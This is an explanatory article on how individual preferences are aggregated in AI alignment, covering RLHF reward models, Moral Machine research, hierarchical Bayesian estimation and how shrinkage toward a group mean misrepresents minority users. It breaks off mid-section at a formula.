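# Minority and disagreeing views when individual preferences are aggregated for AI alignment

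## What does it mean to aggregate preferences, and who counts as a minority?

Preference aggregation means applying a rule that turns many people's preferences into one score, decision or policy. Elections aggregate ballots. A hospital aggregates opinions when it polls its doctors about how to ration a scarce drug and then issues a single guideline. AI developers do something similar when they train a single language model on many people's often conflicting judgments about which answers are good. The study of preference aggregation in AI systems is part of AI alignment, the effort to make those systems act in line with human intentions and values. It borrows much of its vocabulary from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions.

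### From human judgments to a trained model

A language model first learns to continue text. This makes it fluent, but its continuations are not always answers that anyone wants. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form.

Aggregation begins with annotators, the people whose ratings or comparisons of model answers are used in training. Usually, an annotator sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset of such comparisons. The question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. For another dataset, HelpSteer2, annotators instead scored each answer's helpfulness from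 1 to 5, and the difference between two scores serves as the preference.

No one can collect human judgments on every answer a model might produce. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people will judge an answer to be. The standard way to fit it to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores, r(A) and r(B):

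P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The developers then adjust the language model so that it tends to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The trained model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Halpern and colleagues note that if the penalty is weak, even a small gap in score can shift a lot of probability to the higher-scoring answer.

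A comparison shows which answer someone chose but not how much they care about getting it rather than the other (the intensity of their preference). A click on the longer necklace answer looks the same whether the person barely minds which one they get or would find the shorter one useless.

### Value weights

A reward model's score is a single number with no stated reasons. Research on moral choices often uses a more transparent version of the same mathematics. Each feature of an outcome is multiplied by a value weight, which measures how much a person cares about that feature, and the results are added to give the outcome's score. A person's full list of weights is a preference vector.

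Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted weights like these to people's choices between two patients who both need the one available kidney. Suppose only two features matter, the years of life a patient would gain and the number of dependent children. Anna puts a weight of 0.1 on each year and 0.5 on each child. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children; patient B would gain 10 years and has three. With Anna's weights, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts B's lead of 0.5 into a 62 percent chance that she picks B. Ben agrees with Anna on all the facts about both patients, but his weights are 0.2 and 0.1. He scores the patients 4.0 and 2.3, which gives a chance of about 85 percent that he picks A.

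The size of the weights matters as well as their proportions. If both of Anna's weights doubled, she would still favor B, but her chance of choosing it would rise to 73 percent. A large fitted weight may therefore mean that someone cares a lot, or only that they choose very consistently.

In the simplest divided population, people disagree about one feature, such as how much frank criticism an assistant gives when a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. In the 80/20 population, 80 percent of people put a weight of +1 on frankness and 20 percent put a weight of −1. The mean weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, a moderate liking for frankness that nobody in the population has.

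### Estimation and aggregation

Estimation means finding out what a person values, while aggregation means choosing what to do when people value different things. The two can be confused when looking at the number 0.6, which is exactly the population's mean but doesn't match the value of any member. A developer who builds 0.6 into one assistant for everybody is making an aggregation decision, which may be good or bad.

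Research on the Moral Machine treats learning individual preferences and combining them as separate steps. The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and has them choose whom it should spare. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) infers the value weights of individual visitors and explicitly states that it leaves out any method of combining those weights into decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017) covers both steps. It learns weights for 1.3 million people from 18.3 million comparisons, then takes the mean of all the preference vectors. The learned weights do not require a mean. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) criticizes the averaging and discusses using medians instead, or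 letting the preferences of one randomly drawn person decide.

Those figures come to about 14 comparisons per person, which is little data for estimating a whole vector of weights. When data are this scarce, statisticians often use shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate toward the group mean. Its purpose is to estimate each person's values more accurately, though the result can look like a compromise between people.

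Knowing everyone's preferences completely does not settle how to aggregate them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes this point about software that recommends one option to a group. Suppose three friends rate one film 5, 5 and 1, and another film 3, 3 and 3. A rule that adds up the ratings picks the first film, 11 to 9. The least misery rule, which compares only the lowest rating each film received, picks the second.

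*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a general definition of an aggregation rule that fits language models. The rule is a function that takes the share of the population holding each possible ranking of the answers and returns a policy. Given the 80/20 population and a choice between a frank answer and a gentle one, one rule might return the frank answer every time, while another might return it 80 percent of the time and the gentle one otherwise. The second approach is one of three kinds of pluralism that researchers have proposed. The other two are presenting the range of views and adopting a view on request.

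In RLHF both steps happen in a single fit, so the second is easy to overlook. If the annotators share one view of what a good answer is, fitting the reward model estimates that view from imperfect reports. The computation is the same if their views conflict, but Halpern and colleagues argue that it then also aggregates those views, by a voting rule implicit in the mathematics.

### Disagreement and noise

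Whether a disagreement among annotators calls for aggregation at all depends on its cause. Some disagreements come from lapses in attention or unclear guidelines. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the term "noise" for these and uses "signal" for differences that arise because annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Plank had already proposed the neutral term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for disagreement that is genuine or that arises because more than one judgment is plausible.

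A divided population and a uniform one can produce the same totals. If people in the 80/20 population choose between two answers that differ by three units of frankness, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that members of the majority choose the franker answer 95 percent of the time and members of the minority 5 percent, so it receives about 77 percent of all choices. The total would be the same in a population of identical people who each mildly prefer frankness and choose the franker answer 77 percent of the time. Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish the two populations, because 91 percent of people in the divided one would repeat their answer, compared with 65 percent in the uniform one.

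Such second rounds are uncommon. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, notes that researchers measure annotators' agreement with each other far more often than their agreement with themselves.

The kidney research is an exception. In the second of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people judged the same six cases repeatedly in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repeats hard to spot. In one case, the choices split 53 to 47, but the average participant gave their own more frequent answer 86 percent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 repeats would score about 59 percent, because the measure counts whichever patient they chose more often. So the near-even split came mostly from people with fairly settled, opposite views, and only partly from people wavering.

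The contrast is weaker over the full range of possible patients. Statistical models fitted to different participants agreed on 73 percent of cases on average, while models fitted to different sessions of the same participant agreed on 80 percent. The seven-point gap probably understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with each other, because each between-person model used all of a participant's sessions and each within-person model used only one. Even for an artificial chooser who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed only 89 percent of the time.

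A changed answer may reflect a changing preference rather than noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed 404 people the same kidney cases more than once. Participants changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case, and more often on harder cases. Some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether this was fatigue, which an AI system should ignore, or a preference taking shape, which it should perhaps follow.

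A stable answer is also not always a considered one. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish four sources of variation, using the example of annotators who label remarks as offensive or not. Two annotators may have a stable difference of interpretation, where one always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does. "Oh, that's just perfect" is ambiguous, so neither can settle on a label. Both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss." Finally, any annotator may mislabel an easy item once by mistake. The annotator who regularly misses sarcasm would pass a consistency test and look like a dissenter.

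Chew and colleagues avoid this problem by using data in which annotators later judged their own labels. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence follows from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose were whose. How often people rejected their own earlier work varied a lot between annotators but hardly at all between sentence pairs. The procedure distinguishes views that someone stands by from errors that someone keeps making, but four annotators are too few to show how common either is.

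### Four kinds of minority

At its simplest, a minority is fewer than half of a group. But the word covers at least four situations, and a remedy for one may not help in another.

One kind of minority is a lasting group with shared values. Political philosophers call such a group a persistent minority when it loses every vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on democracy gives indigenous peoples within developed societies as an example, and distinguishes their problem from majority tyranny. The majority may sincerely try to treat the group well but follow its own idea of good treatment, which the group does not share. Feffer and colleagues model this mathematically as two groups of unequal size, with a single preference vector for all the members of each. They assume this uniformity to simplify the analysis, not to describe real groups. The 80/20 population has the same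 form.

A single unusual person belongs to no such bloc, and demographic records may be of little use in finding that person. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of annotation data, suggests that on certain items individual differences may account for more of the variation in labels than annotators' recorded characteristics do. A lone dissenter is also much easier to mistake for a careless annotator than 200 people who dissent in the same way. Voting theorists place protections for groups and individuals on one scale. Under a criterion in *k-Approval Veto* (2025), more than a tenth of the voters can keep one of ten candidates from winning by ranking that candidate last. At the individual end of the scale, a rule judges each candidate by the one voter who is worst served.

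A minority can also be the losing side on a single issue. In the kidney study, the less popular patient received 37, 47 and 28 percent of the choices in the three controversial cases, but the same people may not have been in the minority each time. Someone with a one-in-five chance of being outvoted on each of ten unrelated issues will lose two on average, and has about a one-in-ten-million chance of losing all ten. A member of a persistent minority loses all ten. A rule that always sides with the majority can therefore be tolerable for people who lose occasionally but oppressive for a persistent minority.

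People who are thinly represented in the data may not be a minority anywhere else. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalize from a sample of annotators to a much broader population of users. Suppose that 60 percent of an assistant's users speak a language that only 5 percent of its annotators speak. Even a fair rule, applied to those annotators, would treat most of the users as a small minority. Recruiting more annotators who speak the language would correct this, but it would not help the 20 percent who dislike frankness in the 80/20 population. A perfectly representative sample already includes them at their true share, and they are still outnumbered four to one.

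## How does a hierarchical Bayesian model infer one person's values from a group?

A full session on the Moral Machine consists of 13 either-or choices. The model that Kim and colleagues fitted to such choices has 18 value weights per person. Thirteen answers cannot determine 18 weights, because many different sets of weights fit the same answers equally well. A hierarchical Bayesian model narrows the possibilities by using information about other people. It assumes that each person's weights come from a group distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individuals' weights at the same time.

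The idea comes from cognitive science. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses hierarchical Bayesian models to describe how people learn moral principles from those around them. In this theory, each person judges outcomes by weighting abstract concepts such as kinship, and the group's norms arise from its members' weights. Kim and colleagues adapted this to dilemmas with two options.

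### What the Moral Machine recorded

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session on the site has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 include two on each of six topics: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. The site also randomly varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A single session therefore gives very little evidence about how one visitor feels about any one topic, such as age.

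Averaged over millions of sessions, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics divided people into subgroups with opposite average preferences. For example, men and women both favored sparing female characters, though women did so more strongly. So someone who would save the old before the young disagrees with the average of their subgroup, whichever of these characteristics defines it.

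Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan and Indonesia than in the one that includes Latin America. The choice of group therefore affects what a hierarchical model assumes about a person before it has much data on their behavior. The visitors also selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public interested in driverless cars. A "group mean" from these data is therefore the mean of the site's visitors.

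### From characters to a probability

Kim and colleagues first write each outcome as a list of 24 counts, which record how many of each of the site's 20 characters the outcome would save, along with circumstances such as how many of them are crossing on a red light. They then use a grid of zeros and ones to convert the 24 counts into 18 abstract features. Two old men and one old woman become a count of three for "old", and a female doctor counts toward both "female" and "doctor". This means a choice about an old man is also evidence of how the visitor would treat an old woman.

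As in the kidney example, value weights then turn the feature counts into a score for each outcome, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into the chance that the person swerves.

In one of the site's dilemmas, three elderly pedestrians are crossing on red in front of a car carrying a child and two adults. Swerving saves the pedestrians and kills the passengers. Suppose a visitor weighs only three features, giving +0.8 for each young character, −0.2 for each old one and −0.3 for each person crossing on red. Swerving scores 3 × (−0.2) + 3 × (−0.3) = −1.5 and staying on course scores +0.8. The difference is −2.3, which gives a 9 percent chance that this visitor chooses to swerve.

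Adding up features is a simplification, and Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, looked for cases where it fails. They fitted one set of weights for everybody to about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions. Adding up the values of the characters predicted 73.2 percent of held-out choices, and including penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing raised this to 76.3 percent. But the model's predictions were far off in some recognizable cases. In one, a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78 percent of visitors spared the woman, but the model predicted 41 percent because both penalties counted against her.

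Visitors seem to have followed a rule that humans always come before animals. When Agrawal and colleagues added a marker for each of six kinds of dilemma, including humans against animals, accuracy rose to 77.1 percent, close to a neural network's 77.4 percent. The additive form therefore loses little accuracy overall. Treating its weights as a person's values is riskier, because if the model lacks the right feature, fitting a rule like this one distorts the other weights.

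### The group level

So far, nothing connects one visitor to another. Kim and colleagues make the connection with a single assumption:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w_i is the list of person i's 18 weights, w^g is the list of group means, called the group norm, and Σ^g is a covariance matrix that describes how people's weights vary around those means. The group could be a country, a culture or a region.

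The diagonal of the table holds the between-person variance for each feature. A large value means members of the group disagree a lot about that feature, so the group mean is a poor guide to any one of them. The other entries record which weights tend to go together. For example, Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too. If two weights vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, then learning that someone's weight on infants is one point above the group mean raises the best guess of their weight on pregnancy by 0.8 points, even if they have never faced a dilemma involving a pregnant woman. These correlations let a model estimate 18 weights from a handful of choices, but they also make it wrong about people who combine values in an unusual way.

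A Bayesian model needs a prior, a distribution of plausible values before any data come in, for everything it estimates. For the group means, Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution centered on zero, so the model initially favors no type of character. For the covariance matrix, they use the LKJ distribution, which generates random correlation matrices, with its one parameter set to 2. That setting mildly favors weak correlations, so the model links two features only if the choices provide some evidence for the link. The prior matters a lot in small groups because the matrix has 18 variances and 153 distinct covariances, while four people who make eight choices each supply only 32 answers.

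Bayes' rule then combines everything into the posterior, the distribution of plausible values after seeing the choices:

P(weights, w^g, Σ^g | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights | w^g, Σ^g) × P(w^g) × P(Σ^g)

The first factor on the right is high for weights that make each person's recorded choices likely, and the second is high for weights that are typical of the group. An estimate far from the group mean makes the second factor small, so the person's own choices must support it strongly enough to compensate. The model must also estimate the group mean and covariances, so each visitor's choices slightly shift those estimates and, through them, the estimates for everyone else.

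Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 choices by 99 visitors from Denmark. It returned a Danish group norm, a covariance matrix and a separate list of weights for each visitor. The three visitors they present as examples differ visibly.

### What the prediction test isolates

To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 visitors at random and kept each visitor's first 13 choices. They formed groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to everyone's first eight choices, and had it predict the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models, each missing some part of the full one.

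The simplest model has one set of weights for everybody, on the 24 characters and circumstances. The second model also has one set for everybody, but on the 18 abstract features, so its lead over the simplest model measures the benefit of abstraction. The full model's lead over the second model measures the benefit of letting individuals differ. The third model gives each person their own weights on the 18 features but has no group level, so one visitor's data doesn't affect its estimate of another. The full model's lead over the third model measures the benefit of the group level.

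The full model and both one-size-fits-all models predicted better as groups grew. The model of isolated individuals did not improve, because it doesn't use data from other people. The full model benefited from both the person's own data and the group's.

The isolated model also pulls estimates toward a center, because with eight choices and 18 weights per person, it depends heavily on a prior. That center is fixed in advance, while the full model learns its center from the group. The comparison therefore shows that a learned center predicts better than an arbitrary one. It doesn't show that people resemble their group. For the test, Kim and colleagues assumed that each random sample of visitors from anywhere was one group. These visitors had no shared culture, so the test doesn't show whether grouping people by country would have predicted their choices better. The score is also an average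 over all predictions, so it can rise while predictions for unusual people get worse.

Kim and colleagues also checked the model against the response times of 1,727 American visitors. Visitors took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability was close to 50 percent, as one would expect if their own values were nearly balanced in those cases. *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, Kim's master's thesis, treats response time as a third source of fast inference, alongside abstraction and the group. A quick answer may be a sign of how strongly the person prefers one outcome, which the choice itself does not record, but it can also come from someone who isn't paying attention.

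### The shrinkage formula

The balance between a person's own data and the group is easiest to see with a single weight. Let w be a person's true weight on frankness, and let x be the value that their own data suggest. Because the data are few, x misses w by a random error, and the variance of that error is the sampling variance, s². In the group, true weights vary around a mean m with between-person variance τ². If both distributions are normal, the most probable value of w is the one that minimizes

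(x − w)² / s² + (w − m)² / τ²

The first term grows as w moves away from the person's own data and the second grows as it moves away from the group mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives (w − x) / s² + (w − m) / τ² = 0. Multiplying through by s²τ² and collecting the terms in w gives (τ² + s²) w = τ² x + s² m, and therefore

estimate = ω × own data + (1 − ω) × group mean, where ω = τ² / (τ² + s²)

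The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when someone has supplied so much data that the sampling variance is negligible, or when people differ so much that the group mean is uninformative. With no data on a person, ω is 0 and the estimate is the group mean.

In practice, τ² also has to be estimated. The variance of individuals' raw estimates is the sum of the variance from real differences between people and the variance from sampling error. If the raw estimates have a variance of 1.28 and sampling error accounts for 0.64 of it, the remaining 0.64 is an estimate of τ².

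Statisticians have used corrections like this since long before language models. *PEBS* (2026) applies one, taken from Efron and Morris's 1973 work, to individual annotators when calibrating a reward model.

In the 80/20 population, where the weights on frankness are +1 and −1 and their mean is 0.6, the between-person variance is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. Clara belongs to the 20 percent, and her own data correctly average −1. With ω = 0.8, her estimate is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.68. With ω = 0.5, it is −0.20. With ω = 0.25, it is +0.20, which means she likes frankness, although all her own data indicate that she dislikes it. Her estimate has the wrong sign whenever ω is below 0.375.

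These values of ω correspond to plausible amounts of data. Suppose each observation of Clara is a noisy reading of her weight with a variance of 1.92. One observation gives ω = 0.25, three give 0.5 and twelve give 0.8. With two observations, the estimate of her weight is −0.04, which has the correct sign but is very close to zero.

The +0.20 is a reasonable estimate because a single reading this noisy comes out at −1 fairly often for people whose true weight is +1, and there are four times as many of them as people whose true weight is −1. With three observations per person, shrinkage with ω = 0.5 cuts the average squared error across the whole population from 0.64 for the raw readings to 0.32, although the estimates improve only for members of the majority.

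But some of the pull on Clara comes from assuming that weights follow a normal distribution. A normal curve with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64 peaks at 0.6, where nobody is, and puts only about 2 percent of people below −1. Under this model a weight of −1 is extreme, even though a fifth of the population has exactly that weight. A model that used the actual distribution, with 80 percent of people at +1 and 20 percent at −1, would treat the same evidence differently.

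| Observations of Clara | ω | Estimate assuming a normal group | Estimate assuming the two true types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| 12 | 0.80 | −0.68 | −1.00 |

With one observation, the two models give nearly the same estimate for Clara, and both estimates have the wrong sign, because a more accurate description of how values are distributed in the group cannot replace evidence about her. With three observations, the model with two types assigns a fairly high probability to her actual type, while the normal model's estimate is still close to neutral.

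The estimate depends on how informative each question is, as well as on how many questions the person answers. Suppose Clara answers only one question, choosing the gentler of two answers that differ by one unit of frankness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 73 percent of the minority would make that choice, but so would 27 percent of the much larger majority. A model that already includes the two types would give a 40 percent chance that she belongs to the minority and estimate her weight at +0.19. If the answers differ by three units instead, choosing the gentler one raises the chance to 83 percent and moves the estimate to −0.67.

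Kim and colleagues' model has no single ω because it estimates 18 weights together from choices that are only indirectly related to them. The same two variances still govern the result. Each person made only eight choices, so many of the individual weights must lie much closer to the group norm than to what that person's choices alone would suggest.

### An estimate of Clara is not a decision about Clara

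Kim and colleagues' model estimates people's values but doesn't aggregate them into a decision. It can give the probability that a particular Danish visitor would want the car to swerve, but it can't determine what a car in Denmark should do. For aggregation, Kim and colleagues point to Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system as a natural complement to their work.

The separation is easy to overlook, partly because the model produces a group norm. Kim and colleagues call inferring a group's shared values an important step toward an AI agent that makes "socially optimal choices". In the 80/20 population, the norm would be near 0.6. As part of a prior, that number is only the best single guess about a stranger, to be revised as the stranger makes choices. Using it as the setting for everyone's assistant would be an aggregation decision, which accurate predictions do not justify.

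If an assistant answers only Clara, and her taste for gentle answers affects nobody else, the developer has little to aggregate and can act on the estimate of her weight. The remaining problem is whether the estimate is right. Most recent work on group-level priors deals with this case.

### Starting from the group with a new user

An assistant has no record of a first-time user's choices, which engineers call the cold start problem. In the shrinkage formula, ω is then zero, so the estimate of the new user's values is the group mean. Several studies from 2026 measure how good that starting point is and how quickly a person's estimate can move away from it.

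In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) used seven datasets of people's choices among trains, cars, beers or credit cards. They set aside 100 people from each dataset, fitted a hierarchical model to the rest, and used the resulting group distribution as the prior for the 100. Without any data on a person's own choices, this prior correctly predicted which of three cars they would choose 64 percent of the time in an American survey, compared with 34 percent for an uninformative prior. For pairs of credit card offers, the figures were 74 and 51 percent. Personal details such as age and income substantially improved the predictions for only two of the seven datasets, London travel and beer.

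A new product has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo and colleagues had a language model supply the prior. They described the task and the person to it, asked questions such as how much this traveler would pay to save an hour, and converted the answers into weights. This prior beat the uninformative one on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. They also fitted hierarchical models to surveys of increasing size to find the size at which the survey became the better source. By a measure that penalizes confident errors, the language model's prior was as informative as a survey of about 6 to 40 people. On most datasets it was nearly as informative when the language model was given no information about the individual. The prior therefore mostly describes the typical customer, and a new user whose assistant relies on it still starts from a language model's guess at the group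 mean.

Arcanjo and colleagues also had the language model give a plausible range for each of its answers, as a measure of how far the person might be from the guess. The ranges were far too narrow and had to be widened about sixteenfold before the system learned from people's choices as fast as it did with a fixed, generous spread. Narrow ranges slow learning because, in the formula, setting the between-person variance τ² too low also makes ω too low, so a person can keep contradicting the prior with little effect. With a realistic spread, people's own choices gradually outweighed the prior.

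Correlations between weights can speed this up, as Kim and colleagues had expected. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users who each cared about only two to four of 15 possible features of an answer, such as humor, formality or worked examples. Their system learned from complete profiles of other users which preferences go together, then asked each new user five questions. When one simulated user rejected a conversational tone, the system inferred that this user probably wanted formality and asked about formal definitions next.

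Bose and colleagues scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Giving every user the population average, without asking any questions, scored between 72 and 82 in the four subject areas. Asking five questions added four to six points, raising the scores to between 77 and 87, so most of the apparent personalization came from knowing the group. When they removed the correlations, scores stayed near those for the population average however many questions the system asked.

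Simulated users answer more consistently than people do. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the real choices of 631 people who had compared pairs of AI-generated images. Its model treats each person's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations. The model was able to learn real differences between individuals. Among people with 31 to 60 recorded comparisons, it predicted 77.1 percent of held-out choices, compared with 69.3 percent for a version that used the same weights for everyone.

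The group level seemed to contribute much less. Estimating the shared part and the deviations together added 1.1 percentage points for people with 21 to 30 comparisons, 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60, and nothing for those with 11 to 20. The last result is odd because shrinkage should help most where data are scarcest. The likely reason is that the version without joint estimation also pulled each person toward a global set of weights, which Bai and colleagues had fitted beforehand, so the test had no version without shrinkage.

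A prior learned from a group can also make personalization worse for a new person. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had a language model play students with hidden tastes in teaching style. Each student asked 24 questions. For each question, the system picked two of six styles, and the student chose between an answer in each. On the scoring scale, 0 meant picking styles at random and 100 meant always showing the student's two favorites. Learning about each student from scratch scored 30 on eight newly written student profiles. Two methods that started each new student at a population mean learned from earlier students both scored 23.

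Those profiles had little in common. A method that pooled all the students' choices and ignored individuals scored only 17 on them, against 32 and 34 on two other sets, whose students combined traits from a common list. On those two sets, one of the population-mean methods beat learning from scratch by about ten points. Whether a shared starting point helped therefore depended on how much the students had in common, which a developer with a new product would not know in advance.

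Puech and colleagues' system scored 48, 44 and 46 on the three sets, against 30, 27 and 28 for learning from scratch. It describes earlier students as a mixture of several clusters, each with its own mean and spread, so its estimate for a new student can move toward a cluster of similar people instead of the overall average. It always leaves some probability that a new student is unlike any earlier one. It also keeps checking whether the group prior has predicted past students' choices better than learning from scratch would have, and ignores the prior when it has not. In a simulated population with no shared structure, removing that check made results 13 percent worse than learning from scratch.

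In Puech and colleagues' development tests, a single normal distribution did as well as a mixture, provided that the system learned how widely students were spread around the mean. Replacing the mixture with one tight cluster made results 9 to 30 percent worse on the three evaluation sets. A mixture seems suited to a divided population such as the 80/20 one, but the two-type model's large advantage in Clara's table depends on the population falling into two tight camps. An accurate estimate of the between-person variance matters even without such camps.

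People can also correct an estimate directly instead of waiting for their choices to outweigh the prior. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), 450 people judged moral dilemmas while a model inferred their preference weights. In one version of the experiment, each person saw the model's three leading inferences about them in plain language and confirmed or removed each one. Someone in Clara's position, with an estimate of +0.20 after a single choice, could see the inference that she likes frank criticism and remove it.

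## Who is misrepresented when estimates are pulled toward the group mean?

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for some people who, like Clara, are far from the mean. Statisticians have argued about such cases since the 1970s, often using an example from baseball, where early estimates can be checked against the rest of the season.

### The Clemente problem

A baseball player's batting average is the share of their tries that produce a hit. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) predicted the averages of 18 players for the rest of the 1970 season after each had batted 45 times. One set of predictions repeated each player's average so far. The other used a form of shrinkage that gave about 21 percent of the weight to the player's own average and 79 percent to the mean of all 18. Shrinkage cut the total squared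 error by 71 percent and was more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

Efron and Morris had deliberately included Roberto Clemente, who was known from earlier seasons as an exceptional hitter. His average after 45 tries was .400. Shrinkage lowered the prediction to .290, but he then hit .346. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, named this the Clemente problem. A low total error can hide bad estimates of people who really are unusual.

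Clemente's raw average was hardly a better prediction, since it was .054 too high and the shrunk estimate was .056 too low. But a raw average from 45 tries can miss in either direction, while shrinkage this strong will underestimate a hitter of Clemente's ability almost every time.

Thurman Munson's case shows why statisticians accept this. He hit only .178 in his first 45 at-bats, shrinkage raised his predicted average to .244, and he went on to hit .316. Clemente's average after 45 at-bats was also far from the mean, but it mostly reflected his ability, while Munson's was bad luck. A rule that uses only those 45 at-bats cannot distinguish them.

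In *Rejoinder*, a reply to commentators, Efron (2010) asked readers to imagine that the 18 averages were cure rates of experimental drugs for a terrible disease. Lowering the best drug's estimated cure rate from 40 to 29 percent would then seem much less acceptable, even if the total error fell.

### Who gains and who loses

The shrinkage formula makes it possible to calculate who loses. Let d be the distance between a person's true value weight and the group mean. If a developer uses only the person's own data, the expected squared error is the sampling variance, s². Shrinkage multiplies the random error by ω, which reduces its variance to ω²s², but it also moves the estimate toward the mean by (1 − ω)d on average. The expected squared error is therefore

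ω²s² + (1 − ω)²d²

This is larger than s² whenever d² is larger than s²(1 + ω)/(1 − ω), a condition that Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, derive for any fixed weight. With the best weight for the population as a whole, ω = τ²/(τ² + s²), the limit simplifies:

shrinkage raises a person's expected error if d² > 2τ² + s²

Pulling estimates toward the group mean makes them less accurate on average for people whose true weights are far from it, specifically those whose squared distance from the mean exceeds the sampling variance plus twice the between-person variance. If true weights follow a normal distribution, at most 16 percent of people are that far from the mean. When the two variances are equal, about 8 percent are.

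Clemente was just inside the limit. On the scale that Efron and Morris used, s² is 1 and τ² is about 0.26, so the limit is 1.53. If we take his average for the rest of the season as his true ability, his squared distance from the mean was 1.38. After 45 tries, shrinkage therefore had a slightly lower expected error than the raw average, even for him. After 90 tries, s² would have been 0.5 and the limit 1.03, so shrinkage would have raised his expected error.

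In the 80/20 population, the between-person variance is 0.64, and so is the sampling variance with three observations per person. This gives ω = 0.5, and shrinkage reduces expected squared error only for people whose squared distance from the mean is below 1.92. Members of the majority are 0.4 from the mean, a squared distance of 0.16, while members of the minority are 1.6 away, a squared distance of 2.56. With shrinkage, random error contributes 0.16 to everyone's expected squared error, and the pull toward the mean adds 0.04 for the majority and 0.64 for the minority. The totals are 0.20 for the majority and 0.80 for the minority, compared with 0.64 for everyone without shrinkage.

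| Observations per person | No shrinkage, everyone | Shrinkage, majority | Shrinkage, minority | Shrinkage, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The average improves in every row, so a developer who checks only the average will never notice the minority's loss.

With a single observation, shrinkage lowers even the minority's expected squared error, because one raw reading is so unreliable. But squared error measures only distance, and an assistant choosing between a frank answer and a gentle one needs the right sign. Getting the sign right matters most to Clara, and by that measure shrinkage does the most damage when data are scarcest. If the noise is normal, a single raw reading has the wrong sign for 24 percent of the minority, and the shrunk estimate does for 72 percent. With three observations,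 the figures are 11 and 31 percent. For the majority, shrinkage reduces wrong signs to about 2 percent in both cases.

### Gains and losses among real annotators

*PEBS* tests shrinkage on 1,394 annotators from PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries rated the answers of language models. The method starts from an ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's comparisons together. It then fits a straight line for each annotator that converts the model's score into the annotator's own rating on a scale from 0 to 100:

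rating = slope × score + offset

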